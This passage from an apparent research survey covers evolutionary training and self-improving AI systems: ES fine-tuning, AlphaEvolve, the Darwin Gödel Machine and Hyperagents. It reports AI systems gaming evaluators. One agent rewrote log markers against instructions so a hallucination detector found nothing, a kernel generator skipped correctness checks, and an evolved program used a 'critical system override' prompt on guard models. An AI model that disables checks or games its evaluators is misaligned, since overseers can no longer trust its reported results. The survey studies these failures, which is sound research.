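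ES has a more consistent advantage when a model gets several attempts at each problem. This is measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. When Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal computation, GRPO had the higher average at one attempt, and ES had the higher average at 16 and 32. At these larger numbers, GRPO often scored below the model it started from, because it concentrates probability on a few kinds of answer. On their largest model, which has seven billion weights, ES barely changed the average at any number of attempts, so its lead came from GRPO lowering the average. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, report the same pattern in *Beyond the Best Guess* on models of up to 32 billion weights, with ES usually moving ahead at about two attempts. For the largest models, they compared ES with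 reinforcement learning checkpoints that other groups had published.

None of these results shows evolution building a capable language model. In every case, gradient descent did the pretraining, and ES then adjusted the pretrained model using hundreds or thousands of questions. Even this adjustment often takes substantial GPU time with standard ES, according to *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026).

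EGGROLL did train one language model from scratch, a small recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time and computes only with 8-bit integers. With 1,048,576 copies of the network per step, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. The evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Gradient descent can't directly train this kind of network, so ES extends the range of trainable designs, but the compute it needs would be prohibitive for a large model.

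### Reward hacking and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues also tested for evaluator exploits (usually called reward hacking in reinforcement learning), which are ways of scoring highly without achieving the intended objective. They rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, but not for correctness. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model's behaviour. Models trained with ES reached similar levels of reward without this penalty and never produced such strings.

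They attribute the difference to averaging over noisy copies, since an exploit that stops working when the weights change slightly gets a low average reward. Averaging would not protect against an exploit that survives the noise. For example, a model that has learned to flatter a judge might keep doing so after a small perturbation. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one model and one simple reward, tested by the people proposing the method.

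There is more evidence on forgetting, but it is less favourable to ES. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Under ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best. It held steady under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose slightly under GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose two points under ES and fell one point under GRPO.

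Ba and colleagues dispute that ES causes general forgetting. Their ES models moved more than 40 times as far from the starting weights as their GRPO models, yet mostly kept their scores on tasks outside the training set. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting, because that study used only 200 training examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 per task.

The random-walk formula helps reconcile these findings. Drift keeps growing with the number of steps even when the model has nothing left to learn from the task, so a long run on a small dataset keeps moving the weights without any benefit. Hoy and colleagues saw this effect when 300 steps per task badly damaged earlier skills and 100 steps did not. The formula also implies that larger populations should reduce the drift.

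### How learning can guide evolution

When evolution searches over learning rules instead of weights, selection depends only on how well each candidate does after it has learned. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed that selecting this way can make an otherwise hopeless search succeed.

Each simulated organism had twenty genes, each controlling one connection in a small network. A gene could fix its connection as present or absent, or leave it open. Only one of the 2²⁰ possible networks, about a million, was of any use. A network with nineteen correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection on fixed genes had nothing to guide it toward the correct network.

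Hinton and Nowlan gave each organism 1,000 attempts during its life to guess its open connections at random, and it stopped when it found the good network. An organism that was right from birth could expect twenty times as many offspring as one that never succeeded, and those that learned sooner could expect more than those that learned later. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, half the genes were open on average, and only about three organisms had no wrong gene. Those few had a chance of guessing the rest. The ones with more correct genes had fewer connections to guess, so they succeeded sooner and left more offspring. Learning therefore let selection favor organisms that were close to the good network, when otherwise only an exact match would have had an advantage.

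Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. The offspring inherited the genes that made learning fast, but nothing their parents had learned. Wrong genes soon disappeared from the population, but even after 50 generations many genes still left their connections to be set by learning. Once an organism could guess the last few connections in a few attempts, fixing them at birth brought almost no advantage. Selection can therefore favour organisms that learn without ever fully replacing learning with inherited traits.

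In biological evolution, offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, but engineers can copy learning from one network to another. In population-based training, which Bai and colleagues describe in their survey, a weak member of the population copies the learned weights and training settings of a stronger one, then slightly alters the settings. This way, each generation doesn't have to start learning from scratch. The method has trained agents for team video games and simulated football. It can discard candidates that start slowly but would have finished ahead, so later versions also reward the rate of improvement.

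### Evolved learning rules

The search with the least built-in knowledge is AutoML-Zero, by Real and colleagues (2020). It evolves programs with three parts, which set up memory, make predictions and learn from each labelled example. All three start empty. Mutations insert, delete or change instructions from a list of about 65 mathematical operations, none of which computes a derivative. Good programs are extremely rare in this space, as few as one in 10¹² even for trivial tasks. The search still worked because its tasks were tiny, such as telling apart two kinds of shrunken photograph, so one processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

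AutoML-Zero rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, then added known refinements such as normalizing the gradient and averaging the weights over time. On new pairs of image classes, its best program scored 84.1%, against 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It also led on photographs of house numbers, with 88.1% against 85.1%. These models are small by the standards of 2020, and the result is more a rediscovery of old ideas than an advance on current practice, but it shows that selection can assemble backpropagation from elementary parts.

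Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), whose search came up in the dispute over Byrnes's argument, evolved only the loss function of a reinforcement learner. They tested some 20,000 candidate formulas on simple control problems and grid worlds, using 300 processors for about three days. One of the best, DQNReg, is a standard prediction error plus a small penalty on the learner's predicted value. The penalty counteracts reinforcement learners' tendency to overestimate how well their actions will turn out. DQNReg also beat the standard version on several Atari games, although the search had never used images.

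Chen and colleagues (2023) searched for something more immediately useful, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* they started from AdamW, the rule that most practitioners already used, and spent about 3,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) mutating it on small training tasks. They then tested the survivors on larger tasks and stripped out redundant steps by hand. The result was Lion:

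update = −η · sign(0.9m + 0.1g), then m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here *g* is the current gradient, *m* is a running average of past gradients and η is the step size. Because the update uses only the sign, every weight moves by the same amount, apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. It cut the computation for pretraining an image model by up to a factor of five. Its advantage was smaller or absent in other settings, particularly when each update used few examples.

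VeLO (Metz and colleagues, 2022) is a neural network rather than a readable formula. It takes in the gradients and training statistics of another network and outputs that network's weight updates. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies to set VeLO's own weights, scoring candidates by the loss at the end of complete training runs to avoid rewarding rules that only do well early. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, about 40 times the chip-time spent on Lion. They found that VeLO needed no tuning and beat tuned versions of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on most of their 83 test tasks. It did badly on models or training runs much larger than those it had evolved on.

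Rezk and colleagues (2023) then tested VeLO on an independent benchmark in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* They found that VeLO did have a setting that needed tuning for each problem, did not reliably reach better solutions, and reduced the training loss no faster than its competitors. So the largest search in this group produced an optimizer that works on many tasks but has not justified the compute used to train it.

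More recent work has moved from evolving an optimizer's weights to evolving its source code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for optimizers in which a small neural network steers a conventional search while it runs. A language model edits the project's code, and a second agent edits the instructions that both follow, which is a form of self-modification. After each edit, the system trains the new optimizer briefly and stores it in a tree of versions, from which it picks the ones to edit next. Over 100 rounds, starting from a deliberately simple design, it produced optimizers that beat the best human-made ones on three families of mathematical test problems. But the language model already contains much of what people have published about optimization, so this result is weak evidence of what selection can find unaided.

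In all these cases, people supplied most of the structure. They chose the operations, the inputs, the division into learning and prediction, and tasks short enough to test many candidates on. Within those limits, evolution found rules that work, including Lion, which is useful outside the laboratory. AutoML-Zero weakens Byrnes's case against evolving learning algorithms, but its success depended on tests lasting a fraction of a second. VeLO suggests that the computation needed does rise steeply when each test is a full training run.

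### Who sets the internal objective?

People set the internal objective of several of these systems by hand. Hinton and Nowlan built their organisms to recognize the good network and stop guessing when they find it. Lion and VeLO both reduce whatever loss their user supplies, though how VeLO does so is opaque. Such an optimizer could still be used to train a network with goals nobody intended, but those goals would belong to the network rather than the optimizer.

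In AutoML-Zero and the work of Co-Reyes and colleagues, evolution shaped the objective itself. AutoML-Zero's programs receive the correct labels, but the search determines how they turn a mistake into an error signal. DQNReg, a loss function from the Co-Reyes work, is the clearest example of a gap between the outer loop of evolution and the inner loop of learning. The outer loop selected formulas by the reward that agents earned, while an agent trained with DQNReg minimizes prediction error plus a penalty on high value estimates. The agent's objective is therefore a proxy for reward, though an unusually safe one, since anyone can read the formula and see why it helps.

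The language models fine-tuned by ES are harder to classify. ES uses their scores to change their weights, but the finished models receive no score while they work, and nobody wrote an objective into them. These studies measured accuracy, drift and behaviour, and did not look for a part of the network that ranks outcomes, so they leave open whether the models acquired objectives of their own.

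## Can evolution driven by language models improve the system that runs it?

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it. AutoML-Zero could tolerate this because its tests took a fraction of a second, but a search is impractical when each test takes an hour and most are wasted on broken programs. Language-model-driven evolution still selects programs by their scores, but it avoids much of the waste by having a language model write the variations. The model was trained on human code, so its edits are far more likely to make sense than random ones, and it can use earlier programs and their results when it writes a change.

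The predecessor was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built and Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. It evolved one short function at a time. Its best-known result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496 points.

The same method can be applied to the software and chips that run the language model, or to the code of the program doing the searching. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design more capable successors could set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts at self-improvement and divides the current ones by what they change. Some update the language model's weights, while others rewrite only the scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model),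 which is faster and easier to undo. Evolutionary systems that edit themselves have mostly rewritten the scaffold.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, evolves whole programs in any programming language. The user supplies a description of the problem, a seed program with the editable parts marked, and an evaluator.

Suppose the seed program is a rule that assigns computing jobs to servers. A server that runs out of memory while half its processors sit idle wastes those processors. The evaluator could replay a week of past jobs in a simulator and score each rule by how little capacity it wastes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows:

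1. AlphaEvolve samples earlier programs from its database and instructions from a pool of prompts.
2. It gives these to a language model, which replies with an edit. For the job-assignment rule, the edit might steer memory-hungry jobs away from servers that are short of memory.
3. It compiles the edited program and runs the evaluator on it.
4. It ranks the results and adds only the top-ranked correct programs to the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

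AlphaEvolve can divide its database, which serves as an archive, into islands that evolve mostly separately, or organize it by traits such as length and complexity, as a quality-diversity algorithm does. Because one prompt can contain several earlier programs, the model can also combine their ideas, which serves the same purpose as crossover without splicing code blindly.

People still contribute a great deal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. The retailer Coolblue had to make similar choices when it used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand. Its data scientists added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, because an ordinary error score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but a shop that underestimates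 demand runs out of stock.

### What AlphaEvolve has improved

In a 2025 technical report, Novikov and colleagues said that AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. They said it had also sped up a core calculation in training Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AIwire (2025) quoted DeepMind as saying that Google had been deploying AlphaEvolve's algorithms in its data centres, hardware and software for a year.

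Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), a one-year account of the system, reports that Google now regularly uses it in designing its next generation of TPUs, and that engineers put one of its circuit designs directly into the chip. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It also reduced the data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage per request by 20%. Outside computing infrastructure, it raised the share of electricity-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

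Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and to everyone on its cloud service in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects reports from customers. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the speed of a large training pipeline. FM Logistic improved an already optimized warehouse routing system by 10.4%.

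These figures come from Google and its customers, who chose which results to publish, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. But there is some outside evidence that the method works. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on similar principles, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's edits, so the faster training is a case of evolutionary search improving the system that runs it. The effect is small. If each new version of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 cuts. The saving also makes the model cheaper to train but no better at proposing edits. And the loop depends on Google's engineers, who choose the problems, write the evaluators and decide what to deploy.

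### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more direct approach is to have an agent edit its own code. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. This condition also covers its goal, so a Gödel machine can't switch to a bogus goal with easy rewards unless it first proves that the switch is useful according to its present goal. No real software can find such proofs. Whether a new search tool will help a coding agent, for example, depends on how a particular language model uses it.

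Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. It had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Over 80 iterations, the system produced one new agent at a time and built an archive of agents.

The system begins each iteration by choosing a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being chosen rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. A simplified version of this rule gives each agent a weight equal to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.30, so the lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to become the parent.

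The parent then reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. The new agent first attempts ten tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it, because it couldn't produce children. Agents that do well go on to 50 more tasks, and on one of the two benchmarks the best go on to another 140. Testing in stages saves money, but a full run still took about two weeks.

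On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had learned to view files by line range instead of always opening the whole file, to replace a specific string instead of rewriting the file, and to have a language model choose the best of several attempts at a problem.

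Two ablations, each removing one part of the system, produced worse agents. In one, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made every edit. Progress began well but soon tapered off. In the other, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version, so one poor edit made every later improvement harder. The full system could recover from poor edits. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents.

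Much of the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of the language model frozen, and the agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They mention rewriting the training script as a possible next step, but they didn't try it because training a model takes a lot of computation.

The SWE-bench scores also warrant caution because researchers have since found flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These defects affect the absolute scores more than the comparison, because the initial and evolved agents used the same model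 and faced the same tests. But an evolved agent that makes several attempts might be better at getting the model to recall a memorized answer.

Polyglot offers a partial check, since its problems are less likely to appear in training data. The agent evolved only on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved only on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the initial agent's 20.0%.

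### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak relationship. The correlation between the benchmark performance that earlier systems used to choose parents and how well an agent's lineage eventually did was between 0.27 and 0.44.

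The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, which in biology means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's score is the number of tests that it and its descendants have passed, divided by the number they have taken. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 12 of 60 each. The clade has passed 66 of 240, or 27.5%. Agent B passes only 24 of 60, but its three children pass 30 each, so its clade has passed 114 of 240, or 47.5%. A has the higher score on its own tests, but B has the higher clade score. This resembles the two foragers in the first section, where selection came to favour the one whose children did well, except that here the designers have made that effect part of the selection rule.

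To choose an agent, the system draws a random number for each one from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the clade has taken few tests and narrow when it has taken many, so a clade with little evidence still gets chances even if its estimated success rate isn't the highest. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on an agent that keeps failing.

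The clade estimates had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-run success on the two benchmarks. With GPT-5 mini as the language model, the best agent scored 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50% and 53.33% for two earlier methods, and the search used 2.38 times less processor time. The percentages are consistent with a test of 60 tasks, which would make the lead only two to four tasks. The saving in computation and the better predictions are stronger evidence for the method than the final score.

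### Sharing experience between agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful tool invented in one lineage can't spread to another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. The system chooses two parents at a time, giving most weight to performance and some to novelty, which is how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of its nearest neighbours. Both parents read a shared record of each other's code changes, failed attempts and test results, and then each writes its own child.

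With 60 evolved agents for each method, group evolution reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7%. On Polyglot the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues identified nine important new tools that appeared during the SWE-bench runs. The best agent from group evolution had eight of them, while the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five, because the other four had stayed in separate branches.

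The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench reflects both selection and a switch to a stronger model. To save money, Weng and colleagues ran the first two thirds of each search with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the rest with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both methods switched models at the same point, so the comparison between them is fair.

They also inserted bugs into agents and counted the iterations needed to repair them. Group evolution took 1.4 on average and the Darwin Gödel Machine took 5. This result is weak evidence about which method solves problems better, because only group evolution let the damaged agent consult a working relative.

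### Making the improvement procedure editable

An agent that evolves to write better poetry doesn't become better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem by working only on coding, but even there each agent follows a fixed, handwritten procedure for finding improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. Yu and colleagues' system for designing optimizers, described in the previous section, uses a similar arrangement.

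Zhang and colleagues evolved hyperagents to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each method five times and reported the median. On paper review, the test score rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing handmade reviewer. On the robot task, it rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward function that directly used the quantity being measured.

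The starting score of zero exaggerates the first gain, because the initial agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format. In that format, even random guesses on a yes-or-no question would have earned some credit. The comparison with the handmade reviewer is more informative. Versions without the editable meta agent or without the archive scored 0 on paper review. But when people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to each task by hand, it did nearly as well as the hyperagents, and the difference was not statistically significant.

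Another experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. The researchers took hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. The median gain was 0 for the original meta agent and 0.630 for the evolved ones. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620 and moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

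The evolved meta agents had written themselves a tool for tracking scores over time and a memory for storing explanations and plans, both of which are useful on almost any task. However, the initial agent on the mathematics task also scored zero because of its output format. A meta agent that had already learned to fix formatting could raise the score a lot with that lesson alone, so the 0.630 is probably an overestimate of how much its general ability to find improvements had grown.

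In a longer run of 200 iterations, in which the meta agents could keep changing, the hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience on other tasks gave the hyperagents a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it improved their final performance.

### Better, better at improving, or faster and faster

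"Self-improvement" can refer to three different claims. The weakest is that the system gets better at tasks. A stronger claim is that it gets better at improving, so a later version makes larger gains than an earlier one when both have the same starting point and budget. The third, which matters for an intelligence explosion, is that it improves at a rising rate, with each round of improvement reducing the time or resources needed for the next by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems adds.

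| System | Better at tasks | Better at improving | Improving at a rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, mostly by Google's own account | Slightly, through cheaper training of the model that writes its edits | No evidence |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Some evidence, since evolved agents made better editors than the original | No evidence |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Yes | Its designers supplied the better search rule | No evidence |
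| Group-Evolving Agents | Yes, with help from a model upgrade | No separate test | Unclear, because the model changed during the run |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes, on one new task | No evidence |

Of these, only Group-Evolving Agents has a result that looks like acceleration. It progressed faster in the middle and later stages, and Weng and colleagues think this may be because the archive had accumulated more ideas to combine. But the run also switched to a stronger language model late on. That could explain the speedup, though not why group evolution pulled ahead of its rival, which received the same upgrade.

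A benchmark score is also a poor measure of acceleration. It can't exceed 100%, and the last problems tend to be the hardest, so a system whose underlying ability grew steadily could appear to slow down. A better experiment would give meta agents from many points in a long run the same new task and budget, then check whether the gains grow by larger and larger steps. The *Hyperagents* test compared only two points, the original meta agents and the evolved ones, so it can't show whether improvement accelerated.

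Zhang and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement" and point out that the tasks, language models and evaluation stayed fixed. The main experiments also kept the rule for choosing parents fixed, though a preliminary experiment let the system edit it.

The surveys published in 2026 do not support a stronger conclusion. Ren and colleagues find growing evidence that self-improving agents can make substantial gains, but their definition of self-improvement requires only that gains accumulate, not that they speed up. They also note that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, owed much of its success to its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules. They see a similar problem in current systems, which lack a reliable way to judge their own results.

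*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which compares several of the self-editing coding agents, lists "agent framework saturation" among the critical negative results. As the name implies, further changes to the code around a frozen model can eventually bring little benefit. If so, a system that can rewrite only that code would eventually need a better model to keep improving.

### What comes from the model and what comes from selection

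Most of an evolved coding agent's abilities were already in its language model before the search began. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent shows this, because Zhang and colleagues also tested its code with other models that played no part in the search.

| Model inside the agent | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
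| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved code helped all three models, so the search had found something generally useful. But the benefit ranged from 10 points to more than 40, depending on the model. Switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave a higher score than the search had reached, without further evolution.

By a rough calculation, selection contributed very little information. Group-Evolving Agents made 60 choices of parent in its SWE-bench run, each from an archive of at most about 60 agents. Picking one option out of 60 provides about 6 bits of information, so all the choices, including the final choice of the best agent, provided at most 360 bits, enough to encode about 45 characters of text. The best agent's lineage had added 9,663 lines of code, and the rest of the information in those lines came from the language model and the logs of tasks the agents had attempted.

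Byrnes's objection that an outer loop gains too little information per generation doesn't apply to evolution driven by language models. This kind of search needs little new information because gradient descent has already put the knowledge into the model. For the same reason, its success is weak evidence that evolutionary search could produce general intelligence from scratch. The runs are cheap because someone else has paid for the pretraining. Weng and colleagues estimate that a full SWE-bench run costs about $13,000, excluding the cost of training Claude.

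Claims of independent discovery need the same caution. In one of the customer reports that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius collected, a laboratory at Old Dominion University says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s mathematical model of death rates in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature". Even if the laboratory didn't supply the literature, it was very probably in Gemini's training data.

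The language model also brings its own behavioural tendencies. Before any selection takes place, it may already tend to follow instructions, agree with whoever is asking, or report success too readily. Instructions shape behaviour too. Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine works on improving itself because it is prompted to, so this behaviour does not require selection to have produced a drive for self-improvement.

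Selection and the scaffold can still change behaviour a great deal without changing the model's weights. In one *Hyperagents* run, according to the system's own notes, one generation of paper reviewers accepted 25% of submissions and a later one accepted 94% because an edit had overcorrected. The researchers kept the model frozen, so the same dispositions can produce very different behaviour under different instructions.

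Selection is only one possible cause when an evolved agent misbehaves. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve have both produced evaluator exploits, but a language model might try the same exploits without any evolution. Running the initial agent on the same tasks would show how often the model does this before any evolution. If the behaviour then became more common along successful lineages and remained when researchers put a different model into the evolved code, selection would be a much more likely explanation. If it disappeared with the old model, the more likely cause would be that model's training, or how the evolved code brought out its tendencies.

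## What does an evolutionary algorithm actually select for?

An evolutionary algorithm selects for whatever leaves descendants under the exact conditions of the search. This can differ from what people want because the fitness function measures the wrong thing, or because other conditions, such as the mutation rate or when a test ends, also affect which candidates survive.

### High scores without the intended result

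*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In one, Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, so he scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced jumpers, but others produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower earned nothing. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well. When he watched them, he saw a long pole with heavy blocks on top. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

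GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, scores each patch by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in text files, and one candidate deleted the files. The scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing, so the other candidates got perfect scores too, and selection could no longer favor any of them.

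In a third case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve networks that learn during their lives which objects are edible. They reshuffled the edible and poisonous objects every generation, so that networks couldn't inherit the answer, and scored the networks on what they ate. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could eat correctly by doing the opposite of what its last reward indicated. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

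Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand mutation while preventing them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria randomized the inputs, organisms evolved that used their faster copying method only some of the time, so many passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the real environment and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

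The 32 anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues show that exploits don't require a sophisticated candidate. We can't use the collection to estimate how often exploits occur, because the anecdotes were chosen from 90 submissions for being surprising.

Lehman distinguishes exploits from harmful side effects, such as when a robot achieves its objective of reaching a destination but breaks a vase on the way.

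### Exploits written by a language model

When a language model writes the variations, an exploit can involve coordinated changes that random mutation would almost never produce. One mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length.

A well-documented case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents by having them edit their own code. The language model inside its agents sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call as ordinary text, complete with results for tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that prevented this. Each agent's program added special markers to its log at every real tool call, and their scoring code checked whether these markers appeared in the model's own text, which meant that the model had imitated a call. An agent earned one point for a log without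 imitations, and then a second if the model used tools in every call.

One agent replaced the markers used by the detector with a different log format, despite instructions not to change them. This left the detector with nothing to find, so the agent scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem. Another agent, which removed imagined tool calls from the output, scored 1.67 without an exploit, so selection on this score would favour the agent that had disabled the detector. The exploit took only two modifications from the initial agent, so long selection for cheating can't explain it. The model's own tendency to make such edits is a more likely cause.

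Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and repeatedly found loopholes in their verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. Some verifiers checked only selected points for a condition that must hold everywhere. A verifier that checked whether a function is positive only at multiples of 0.1, for instance, would accept cos(20πx), which equals 1 at those points but falls to −1 halfway between them.

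Numerical tolerances cause similar trouble. Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, describes a search for polygons in which every vertex has four others at equal distances from it. In his account, reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, the first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Points that almost coincide can satisfy such a verifier, because all the distances between them are close to zero.

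In another experiment, evolved programs had to question three guards, some of whom lied, and choose among doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The program that earned the full $110 told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to answer truthfully. The evaluator had scored a correct solution too low, which created pressure to find an exploit.

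If the score omits part of the task, including that part in the instructions doesn't make up for it. In a tiling problem, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for grids of every size, but scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. It found the best construction for perfect squares, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

Exploits can also mislead the people who publish the results. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts failed to verify the claimed speedups. Sakana then admitted that its system had sometimes used a memory exploit to skip the correctness check, which can make a kernel extremely fast because it no longer has to give the right answer.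 Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user had noticed the exploit while examining some of the kernels.

### Faster search towards a faulty target

In Lo and Zhao's model, a more powerful search with a faulty score only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner. Their theorem gives the speed of the search and the size of the loss that remains.

The agent's behaviour is a number *f*, the probability that it chooses action A over action B. Action A succeeds in a share *p* of generations, and B succeeds in the rest. Long-run growth is highest when *f* equals *p*. At any other value, the growth lost per generation is

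R(f) = p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the correct value is 0.6 but the evaluator's target is 0.7. In each generation the agent creates *n* variants, each a random fraction of the way towards 0.7. It keeps the one closest to 0.7, then moves a little closer by learning.

The loss measured against the evaluator's target shrinks exponentially towards zero. With the settings from Lo and Zhao's simulations, it shrinks by about 56% per generation with one variant and by nearly 80% with very many. The true loss settles at R(0.7), or about 0.023, however many variants the agent generates.

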